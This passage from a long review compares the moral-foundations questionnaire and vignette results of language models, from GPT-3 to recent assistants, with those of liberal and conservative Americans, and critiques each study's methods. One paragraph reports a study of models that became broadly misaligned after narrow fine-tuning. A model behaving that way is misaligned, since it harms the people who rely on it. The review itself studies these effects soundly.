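Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the relevance items to GPT-3.5, the same engine as DaVinci3. Their survey first asked for the respondent's politics, on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. With the options in reverse order, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%. It nearly always picked the last option on the list, so its stated politics meant very little.

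But its ratings of the foundations barely changed. The table gives the averages for both sets of runs and for a large sample of YourMorals.org visitors.

| Foundation | GPT-3.5, "conservative" | GPT-3.5, "liberal" | Human liberals | Human moderates | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.84 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 4.26 | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Loyalty | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 3.03 |
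| Authority | 3.34 | 3.36 | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.81 |
| Sanctity | 3.07 | 2.88 | 1.44 | 2.09 | 2.88 |

Both sets of runs were closest to human conservatives when measured by summed differences. The "conservative" runs were 2.70 points from conservatives and 3.58 from liberals, while the "liberal" runs were 2.92 and 3.34 points away. Park and colleagues describe the "liberal" runs as showing right-leaning foundations in a self-declared liberal. They also used Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two profiles regardless of their overall level. The "liberal" runs were slightly closer to moderates than to conservatives on both of these measures.

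The right-leaning result comes entirely from authority and sanctity. On those two foundations, the "conservative" runs differ from human conservatives by a total of 0.72 points and from liberals by 3.09. On care, fairness and loyalty, they are closer to liberals, with a total difference of 0.49 points, compared with 1.97 from conservatives. GPT-3.5 rated authority as more relevant than even conservatives do, and loyalty about as low as liberals do. No human group in the table has that combination, and calling it conservative obscures this.

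### A form with the same answer everywhere

Human conservatives give the five foundations similar weight, so a respondent who doesn't distinguish between the foundations will tend to resemble conservatives. The human averages that Park and colleagues used make it possible to calculate how far a form with the same answer to every question would be from each group.

| Answer to every item | Distance from liberals | From moderates | From conservatives |
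|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.71 | 4.47 | 5.64 |
| 3 | 5.59 | 3.43 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 6.73 | 5.53 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 11.65 | 10.53 | 9.36 |

Answering 3 to every question gives a result less than half as far from conservatives as GPT-3.5's answers were. Conservatives are also the nearest group when the answers are all 4s or all 5s, because their five averages add up to more than those of liberals or moderates. But all 2s are closer to liberals than to conservatives. Random answers would average 2.5 on every foundation, which is about as far from moderates (3.05 points) as from conservatives (3.14), and much further from liberals.

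This explanation fits DaVinci2 well. Its default profile was fairly even, with fairness and care highest and authority lowest. The profile's distance was 1.23 from Project Implicit conservatives and 4.03 from liberals. A form with 3 for every answer would be about 1.0 from the conservatives and 3.9 from the liberals in the larger Project Implicit sample of 2,212 people, averaging their relevance and agreement scores. The match is only approximate because the samples differ, but a respondent with no moral views could also have been labeled conservative.

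GPT-3.5's profile, by contrast, wasn't flat. Its averages run from 2.24 to 4.26, and a general tendency to rate everything highly should have raised loyalty along with authority and sanctity. The content of the items must have affected its answers.

Independent evidence suggests that models of this period often answered surveys with little regard for content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census questionnaire, to 43 models, including GPT-3 engines. Many of the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers tended to be spread almost evenly, especially those of models without further tuning. The models therefore seemed most similar to whichever groups of people had the most evenly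 spread answers. The study didn't include the MFQ, but the same effect could make models resemble conservatives there, because conservatives' averages lie close to the middle of the scale.

The published scores can't show whether a flat profile comes from indifference or from acquiescence, since a mild habit of agreeing and a mild concern for everything both produce 3s. Negated items would help, because a GPT-3 engine's agreement both that chastity is an important virtue and that it isn't would have indicated acquiescence. The Delphi study did include negated items. Delphi agreed with all 15 statements but disagreed with almost all of their direct negations, so it was at least responding to what they meant.

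### What the models had read

Abdulhai and colleagues raise the possibility that GPT-3's training text contained completed questionnaires, mostly from conservatives. They consider this less likely because prompts that changed DaVinci2's scores also changed how much it offered to give to charity. This evidence is indirect, because a prompt can change both kinds of answer wherever the default scores came from. A simpler objection to the idea is that liberals greatly outnumbered conservatives among the people who took the MFQ online, so a collection of their answers would probably have made a model's answers more liberal.

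Newer models have certainly learned something about the questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the MFQ and three other psychological questionnaires. When the researchers removed the key word from an item, the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When asked to aim for a given score, GPT-5 missed by only 0.1 points on average. The models also matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, but they could do this without having memorized the items, since an item about compassion obviously concerns care. Han and colleagues found weaker signs of memorization for the MFQ than for two of the other questionnaires, which measure personality and values.

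None of this shows what GPT-3 had memorized. Memorizing the questionnaire wouldn't by itself make a model's answers conservative, because texts about Moral Foundations Theory also describe the typical liberal profile.

Park and colleagues favour the broader explanation that internet text leans conservative if pages are weighted by the attention they attract. They cite, for example, findings that right-leaning media were more visible in Google searches and that Twitter's recommendations favoured conservative content. But these findings concern what people are likely to see. Whether the same material was also more likely to end up in OpenAI's training data is a guess, and Park and colleagues present it as one. Outsiders can't check it without the data, and the MFQ scores would look the same whether a model had learned conservative opinions or only a tendency to rate authority highly.

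### Training on human feedback

DaVinci3 was the only model in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues whose nearest human group was moderate. They suggest that training on human feedback had corrected a slight conservative bias. By the study's own distances, DaVinci3 was closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine human groups, further from three, and equally far from one. These results don't support their claim that the training also moved the model further from people in general.

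Comparing the two engines is a poor test of feedback training because both were tuned on human feedback. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) classifies all the OpenAI engines with names beginning in "text-" this way, including DaVinci2, DaVinci3, Curie and Babbage, whether the tuning used supervised or reinforcement learning. Any difference between the two engines could come from the method of tuning, the feedback itself or other changes that OpenAI made between versions.

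Later models didn't show the right-leaning pattern. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the same relevance items to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. All four rated loyalty as less relevant than people did, and all but Llama 2 also rated sanctity lower. By contrast, GPT-3.5 had rated sanctity as high as conservatives do. The models didn't differ from people in a consistent direction on authority. The number of usable answer sheets ranged from 100 for GPT-4 to 23 for Llama 2.

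GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 described themselves as moderate in every valid answer, and Gemini did so in 42 of 47 runs. Reversing the order of the options made no difference, whereas GPT-3.5 had switched from one extreme to the other. But "moderate" is the middle option in either order, so a model that tended to pick the middle option would also give the same answer after the reversal.

Almeida and colleagues suggest that companies' alignment work since GPT-3 steered the newer models toward moderate answers. The timing fits, and Delphi is a loose precedent, since it also had extra training on human judgments and its profile didn't look conservative. But the newer models also differ from GPT-3 in their training text and, except for GPT-4, in who built them. To isolate the effect of training on human feedback, a researcher would have to give one model the same questions before and after that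 training.

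## Do today's assistants answer like liberals?

Mostly they do, though this depends on what counts as answering like a liberal. Nearly every assistant with published scores rates care and fairness above the binding foundations. Overall, most are closer to American liberals, but some are closer to conservatives. A few of the "liberal" assistants also differ more from the average liberal than the average conservative does.

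Nobody appears to have published MFQ or MFQ-2 scores for the leading assistants of December 2026. The newest closed model with published MFQ answers seems to be OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested it and eight other assistants in April 2026 and reported the results in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*.

Two larger comparisons date from late 2025. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) gave the original MFQ to 15 assistants from six companies. The table also includes the default answers that Andersen and Dichas collected in Norwegian and those that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled from four models.

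| Study | Models | Human baseline | Nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and six others | None for the MFQ | Not tested |
| Andersen and Dichas, 2026 | Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B | 1,282 Norwegians | Only one group; Gemma 4 is closest to its average |
| Haslett and colleagues, 2025 | 20, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | 515 Americans and 517 Chinese | Americans, for all 20 |
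| Costa and colleagues, 2025 | 15, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 | None in the study; Project Implicit averages from 2009 substituted | Liberals for 12, conservatives for 3 |
| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek chat, Wizard-Vicuna 30B | Project Implicit liberals and conservatives | Neither, in the researchers' reading |

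### Which foundations come first

Costa and colleagues asked each question ten times in separate conversations and had the model give a number before its reasoning. Of the 15 assistants, 14 scored highest on care and fairness. The averages across all 15 were 4.11 for care and 4.41 for fairness, compared with 2.53 for loyalty, 2.55 for authority and 1.95 for sanctity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, scoring 3.00 on fairness, 2.50 on sanctity and 2.00 on each of the other foundations. I am wary of this profile.

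Costa and colleagues describe the printed standard errors as variation between runs. But Sonnet 4.5, the steadiest model in their study, has a standard error of a full point on fairness. Two answers of 2 and 4 would give exactly that error and Sonnet's mean of 3, so its profile may rest on the few items it rated.

Shao and colleagues found the same general order in 2026. Across their nine models, fairness and care tended to score above the midpoint and sanctity below it, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and sanctity. Their prompt let models answer "N/A" when an item had no stable counterpart for an AI, and 15% of MFQ items still had no rating after up to five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the most missing ratings, at 38% across all seven questionnaires, so its unusual profile may be based on fewer answers than the other models' profiles. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work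 for Large Language Models?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority.

The clearest exceptions are Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Averaged over Andersen and Dichas's runs, Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 out of 36 on sanctity, compared with 20.0 for Norwegians. Qwen3-8B exceeded the Norwegian average on sanctity by a similar amount and scored below it on care. Both models scored at least as high on sanctity as on the individualizing foundations.

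As with Delphi, putting care and fairness first is weak evidence of liberalism, since moderate Americans and Norwegians as a whole do the same.

### How close the whole profile is

A profile's level is the average of all its scores, and its shape is the differences between those scores. A simple measure of shape is the gap between the average individualizing score and the average binding score. The table gives this gap for the 15 assistants that Costa and colleagues studied, and the summed absolute distance from each political group. The human figures are averages of the Project Implicit volunteers' relevance and agreement scores. Those volunteers answered an earlier set of agreement statements, so small differences in distance mean little.

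| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Gap | From liberals | From conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human liberals | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.23 | 2.42 | 1.98 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Human conservatives | 3.21 | 3.08 | 2.52 | 3.23 | 3.03 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
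| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.50 | 4.82 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 1.35 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4.50 | 4.33 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.50 | 4.72 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
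| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.02 | 4.88 | 2.17 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
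| Llama 4 Scout | 4.12 | 4.83 | 3.37 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Twelve assistants are closer to liberals and three to conservatives, but DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are almost equally close to both groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o have ordinary liberal profiles. GPT-4.1 is much closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it is still 3.9 points from the average liberal, farther than the average conservative is (3.4 points). Its gap of 3.1 is about twice the liberal gap. GPT-4.1 is therefore not a typical liberal, but it isn't necessarily a strange respondent, because an individual liberal could easily be three points from the group's average.

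The assistants' results are more uniform by shape than by distance. Thirteen of the 15 have a gap at least as large as that of human liberals. GPT-4o mini is among them, although its high scores on all five foundations put it closer to conservatives by distance. Lowering all five scores equally to match each group's overall level in turn would put it 1.1 points from liberals and 3.6 from conservatives. Its priorities are therefore liberal, but its unusually high scores hide this in a plain distance measure.

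Gemma 4 resembles the majority. Its care and fairness scores of 33.0 and 33.3 are about six points above the Norwegian averages, while its binding scores are close to them. Its care and fairness scores average about 11 points higher than its binding scores. That is roughly 1.8 points on the American scale, slightly more than the gap for American liberals. Andersen and Dichas didn't divide their Norwegian respondents by politics, so Gemma 4 can't be compared with the Norwegian left or right.

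Haslett and colleagues compared only the shape of respondents' answers, not their overall level or spread. They standardized each respondent's 36 answers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then computed the cosine similarity between each model and each person, which for standardized answers equals the correlation. All 20 models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, and this tilt was no smaller in Chinese models than in American ones. Some of the tilt isn't specific to models, since the Chinese participants' average answers were also slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But every model's tilt was substantially larger.

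This result is about nationality, so it can't show whether the models resemble liberal Americans. Leaving out the loyalty or authority items brought the models' answers closer to those of people in general, so the models seem to differ from both populations on those foundations.

Other kinds of test also suggest a liberal slant. Kirgis found one in ratings of concrete wrongs. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-played scenarios. Liberal traits averaged 16.4 out of 20 and conservative traits 9.3, and deference to authority scored lowest of the traits reported.

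### The pooled answers that matched neither side

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues reached a less liberal result. Without any persona, their four models together scored higher than both human groups on every foundation:

| Foundation | Points above liberals | Points above conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
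| Sanctity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The models were closer to liberals on care and fairness and closer to conservatives on the other three foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models lean toward neither side. They suggest that the models' general tendency to agree, or the researchers' own prompt, may have raised the scores.

The differences in the last column, however, are fairly even. If the models' overall level matched that of each group, they would be only 0.6 points from conservatives and 2.6 from liberals. The pooled profile therefore has a distinctly conservative shape, and it looks liberal on care and fairness only because all its scores are high. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Fairness was the only foundation on which the models' neutral answers differed significantly from their answers in a conservative role.

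The models and people may have been scored on different scales. The final prompt asks for answers from 0 to 5, but the paper gives a scoring range of 1 to 6 and doesn't describe a conversion. If the human scores had run from 1 to 6 and the models' from 0 to 5, the models' average on fairness would have been about 5.06, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 5. This assumes that the human data are the Project Implicit averages, and the differences between liberals and conservatives implied by the table do match the differences in those averages to within 0.02. The opposite mismatch is harder to rule out. If someone had added a point to the models' answers but not to the people's, the models would really have scored below conservatives on all five foundations.

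Both sets of scores were probably on the same scale, in which case the published differences hold. Costa and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini scored high on every foundation. Even a constant error of one point would change only the overall level of the scores, not their conservative pattern.

It is unclear why this shape differs so much from that of most assistants. The pool included Wizard-Vicuna, an "uncensored" open model with little safety training, but one flat profile would not explain the difference. If Wizard-Vicuna had no gap and the other three models each had a gap of 1.7, like GPT-4o mini in the other study, the pooled gap would have been about 1.3, but it was about 0.5. The statements, the prompt or the higher sampling temperatures may have contributed.

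### Possible causes

Haslett and colleagues name training text as one likely cause, citing an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English. That could explain why Chinese models resemble Americans, but not which Americans they resemble. Park and colleagues explained GPT-3.5's answers by arguing that internet text leans conservative, so researchers have used much the same text to explain opposite profiles.

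Base models offer a better test because they have had no post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether models relate morality to values such as universalism and tradition in the expected directions. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B passed six of seven checks, the same number as its post-trained version. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B passed all seven, while its post-trained version passed five. Much of the structure therefore seems to come from the pretraining text. But these checks don't show which values a model favours, and a base model could have learned the liberal and conservative patterns equally well.

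Post-training can change the scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions that became misaligned after fine-tuning on trivia, meaning that they were prone to bad behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. On the study's own MFQ-2 scale, which is centred on zero, the average scores for care, proportionality, loyalty and authority all changed sign. This shows that a profile is easy to change, but it is little evidence of what produced the profile originally.

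*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) comes closer to the comparison needed to answer this question. It compares pairs of models that share pretraining but differ in post-training, though it uses values and personality questionnaires instead of the MFQ. Post-training consistently changed a separate measure of the models' values, but the questionnaire scores did not consistently shift in the same way. A liberal MFQ profile after training on human feedback might therefore reflect a change in how the model answers questionnaires as much as a change in its other behaviour.

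If developers' policies were the main cause, models from the same company should resemble each other more than they do. GPT-4.1 scored 0.98 on sanctity and GPT-4.1 Nano scored 3.52, and the two fall on opposite sides of the political comparison. Conversely, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek all have models with clearly liberal profiles. China requires its companies' models to embody "socialist core values", but there was no detectable difference in which population the Chinese models resembled. The companies' results may not be independent, however. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on output from GPT models, and a model trained that way could pick up their profile.

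The most specific explanation is caution about harm. Companies train assistants to be harmless, and care is the foundation concerned with harm. Haslett and colleagues found that leaving out the care items reduced the models' tilt toward Americans by about a third, more than leaving out any other foundation did. American participants and the models both rated care highest, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. But this explanation predicts that care should stand out, and fairness scored higher than care in 12 of the 15 assistants Costa and colleagues tested. A single item may explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's care score and standard error match five answers of 5 and one of about 1, and the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being is an obvious candidate for the low answer. Harmlessness training also doesn't directly explain low scores on loyalty or sanctity.

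Those low scores may simply reflect that some items hardly apply to a language model, which has no country whose history it could be proud of. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, models left 27% of loyalty items and 22% of sanctity items unanswered, compared with roughly 10% for the other foundations. A model that has to give a number might choose a low one when an item hardly applies to it. If so, its loyalty scores should be lowest on items about its own country and family, and higher on items about whether betrayal matters. Shao and colleagues have released their raw answers, so this would be fairly easy to check.

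## How do models judge concrete wrongs, compared with Americans?

Every item in the Moral Foundations Vignettes describes something another person does, so a model doesn't have to answer about a country or family of its own. The respondent reads a one-sentence scenario, such as a mayor saying that the neighbouring town is much better, and rates the act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Four researchers published the 132 vignettes in 2015.

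Each vignette is meant to violate only one foundation. So the fairness vignettes are about cheating and free riding and avoid race and gender, while the loyalty vignettes avoid open harm. The set also covers liberty (freedom from coercion), a sixth foundation that Haidt and others proposed later and that the MFQ doesn't score. Another 16 vignettes describe acts that are odd but not wrong.

About 30 Americans rated each vignette and chose the main reason the act was wrong. The researchers kept a vignette only if at least 60% chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any one of the others. The table gives an example for each foundation, with its average rating and the average for all of that foundation's vignettes.

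| Foundation | Example | Rating | All vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | A girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a play | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Fairness | A marathon runner takes a shortcut to win | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Loyalty | A mayor calls the neighbouring town much better | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Authority | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Sanctity | A family eats its dog after a car has killed it | 3.2 | 2.8 |
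| Liberty | A man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| None (odd acts) | Someone reads the end of a spy novel first | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average for loyalty may be low because the vignettes describe betrayals that are milder than the cruelties, so it doesn't show that Americans care little about loyalty. Comparing how a model and people rate the same vignettes is more informative.

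### Where models and Americans differ

Kirgis made this comparison in 2025 with 116 of the vignettes and 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. The newest included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Each request contained one vignette. Kirgis subtracted the average American rating from each model's rating and averaged the differences by foundation.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as Americans did. But they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis's website lists no later version of the study with newer models.

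A second test supports the loyalty result more clearly than the care result. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) gave 90 of the vignettes to six models, five times each in different orders. They had no human sample, but the published American averages allow a rough comparison. The models averaged 1.50 on loyalty, half a point below Americans. On care, DeepSeek V3 (3.13) was stricter than Americans, but GPT-4 (2.52) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.31) were more lenient. The models averaged 2.86 on fairness, about the same as Americans. All six rated violations of the individualizing foundations as worse than violations of the binding ones, by between 0.53 points (Grok 3) and 0.93 (Claude 3), compared with about 0.4 for Americans.

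The choice of vignettes may explain the disagreement about care. Half of the 32 care vignettes describe mockery and other hurtful behaviour, and the other half describe physical harm to people or animals. Kirgis's total of 116 vignettes is consistent with his using only one half, and both of the care examples he prints describe mockery. If he used only the first half, his models were stricter than Americans about hurt feelings, but may not be stricter about harm in general.

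Kirgis interprets the overall pattern as a liberal slant, but the American data support this only in part. When the vignettes' developers tested the full set on a second sample, conservatives rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more harshly, while liberals rated physical harm and coercion (violations of liberty) more harshly. Ratings of cheating (violations of fairness) and hurtful remarks had no clear relation to politics. The models therefore resemble liberals in being lenient about loyalty, authority and sanctity and strict about liberty, but their strictness about fairness does not indicate a liberal slant on this test.

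The human baseline is also narrower than Kirgis suggests. He calls it a nationally representative sample of 416 people, but the vignettes' developers recruited people aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. It is a single sample from more than a decade ago. In one sanctity vignette, a gay man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink, and respondents rated this 2.6 on average. A model that rated it 1 would count as lenient about sanctity, but many Americans might rate it similarly today.

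The vignettes have been public since 2015, so they, and perhaps their published ratings, may be in the models' training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows how familiar wording can mislead a model. The study made small changes to 30 published moral scenarios, some from this set, that altered their meaning. People rated someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves at 2.56, and someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children at −0.32. GPT-4o mini rated them at 3.70 and 3.81. Memorization could make models look more like people than they are, but it can't easily explain the loyalty gap, because a model that had memorized the published ratings should have given similar ones.

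### Is the loyalty gap about honesty?

Kirgis suggests that the loyalty vignettes often set loyalty against honesty, which developers deliberately train models to value. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year may be telling the truth. A model that rates this as only slightly wrong might still value loyalty but put honesty first.

The vignettes give this idea some support. In about half of the 16 loyalty vignettes, someone is disloyal by saying something, usually an unflattering opinion of their own country, town or school. In the others, the disloyalty is an action, such as a coach celebrating with the team that has just beaten his own, or a man leaving the family business for its main competitor. If honesty explains the gap, models should differ from Americans more on the vignettes about speech than on those about actions. Kirgis leaves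 the idea as a hypothesis, but it could be tested directly with his ratings.

Models may instead judge acts mainly by the harm they do. The loyalty vignettes contain little harm by design, and several of the sanctity vignettes describe consensual or solitary acts. This would explain why models are lenient about both sanctity and loyalty, while honesty can't explain both. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test for models that read images as well as text, fits this explanation. Most of the models it tested did worst on sanctity violations, and they often classified wrongs as acceptable or as outside morality. But harm alone doesn't explain why the gap is largest for loyalty, so honesty may account for part of that gap.

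### Developers and model size

Kirgis used principal component analysis to see which models resemble one another. This method finds the weighted combination of vignettes on which the models' ratings vary most, then a second, independent combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each model's scores on the two combinations give its position on a map. The first axis mostly reflected how severely models judged disloyalty. The second mostly separated models that were strict about sanctity from those that were strict about fairness and liberty.

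Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. OpenAI's models, except for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, formed a distinct group and rated loyalty violations especially low. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were generally closer to the American average than the recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The wording of the models' short justifications also differed by developer, and xAI's models used less language about care and fairness.

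Almost every developer's larger and more capable models were further from the American average than its smaller and older ones. The larger models gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty.

Stronger models' loyalty ratings move away from the American average in a consistent direction, which suggests that the models' judgments of these acts changed. More decisive answers could also move the ratings away from that average, because it is 2.0, the midpoint of the scale, and noncommittal answers would be close to it. But decisiveness alone could raise the ratings as easily as lower them.

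The evidence for a general trend is limited. The comparison includes only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, and three from Meta. Size, age and training methods also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The map shows only part of the variation, and Kirgis says in his appendix that it is based on 16 sets of answers, although he tested 21 models.

Post-training could explain why the models group by developer, since each company does it differently. So could pretraining text, which each company also chooses for itself, and Kirgis says his study can't identify the cause. He suggested beforehand that Anthropic's models might respond more strongly to fairness and loyalty than OpenAI's, because Anthropic trains them partly on a written set of principles. The results from Oliver and colleagues don't support this, since Claude 3 averaged 1.19 on loyalty and 2.93 on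 fairness, slightly below GPT-4 on both.

Kirgis also ranked the models on each foundation and correlated the rankings, to check whether models that were strict about one foundation tended to be strict about another. The rankings for loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated strongly with one another, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. The rankings for care and fairness did not, even though both are individualizing foundations. Care instead correlated with authority and sanctity.

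Kirgis attributes this to developers' efforts to prevent toxic output of any kind. If his care vignettes were mostly about mockery, a simpler explanation is that some models are stricter about rudeness. Many of the authority vignettes also describe rudeness, such as interrupting a teacher or calling a professor a fool, so these models would rate both kinds harshly without necessarily being strict about cheating. The correlations are uncertain in any case, because with 21 models a rank correlation must exceed roughly 0.43 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and models from the same company are not independent.

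### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

An earlier study, *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scored five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, against people's answers. It adapted both the MFQ and the vignettes to use choices instead of ratings. In the first part, a model agrees or disagrees with a statement. If people's average answer is 2.73 out of 5, agreeing earns 2.73 points and disagreeing earns 2.27. In the second part, the model picks the more moral of two statements and earns a point if the human averages favour the same one.

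GPT-4 scored highest on the vignettes in the first part, with 52.8 points to Llama 2's 51.4, but GPT-3.5 scored highest in the second part. Ji and colleagues conclude that some models recognize moral language without understanding it deeply. This is hard to judge from the scores because either answer earns nearly the same number of points when people are divided, so small differences in the totals are weak evidence.

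Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed newer models pairs of vignettes and asked which act was worse. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered without reasoning first. The researchers split care into physical and emotional harm, which gave them seven kinds of violation. They sorted the vignettes into six sets by severity and presented every pair in both orders.

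The table compares Americans' average rating of each vignette used with the ranking from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The two models produce the same ranking when their choices are averaged over all sets and both orders.

| Violation | American rating | Americans' rank | GPT-5.2 and Gemini's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 3.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctity | 3.13 | 2 | 2 |
| Emotional harm | 3.00 | 3 | 5 |
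| Fairness | 2.97 | 4 | 4 |
| Liberty | 2.65 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority | 2.50 | 6 | 6 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 7 | 7 |

The only difference is that liberty and emotional harm have changed places. DeepSeek and Grok also put physical harm first, loyalty last, and liberty above emotional harm. The models are therefore strict about coercion in both their ratings and their choices. Their low ranking of loyalty is less informative, because Americans also rated the loyalty vignettes as the mildest in every set.

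These averages combine results that often depended on the order within each pair. When Wasson and colleagues reversed that order, the ranking changed, or the choices departed from a consistent ranking in a different way, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second to last in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets. Llama 4 had no consistent ranking even after averaging. Kirgis's ratings avoid this order effect because his models saw only one vignette at a time.

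## Do a model's questionnaire scores predict its concrete judgments?

People's MFQ scores predict their concrete moral judgments moderately well. In the study that introduced the Moral Foundations Vignettes, respondents completed both instruments. The five MFQ scores together explained between 17% and 38% of the variance in how harshly people rated each type of violation. The score for the matching foundation always contributed to the prediction, so people who scored high on loyalty tended to rate disloyal acts as worse. Unless a language model's scores also predict its judgments, a "liberal" profile describes only how the model answers the questionnaire.

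### GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on both instruments

Nunes and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's MFQ scores were related to their judgments of concrete situations. They gave each model the MFQ and 68 vignettes in the same conversation, with the MFQ first in 100 runs and the vignettes first in another 100. After they excluded answer sheets that were incomplete, invalid or failed the attention checks, 189 remained for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Of the 42 sheets excluded for Claude, 41 came from runs that began with the vignettes.

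They first checked whether each instrument hung together, treating every run as a participant. The table gives Cronbach's alpha averaged over the foundations.

| Respondents | MFQ | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |

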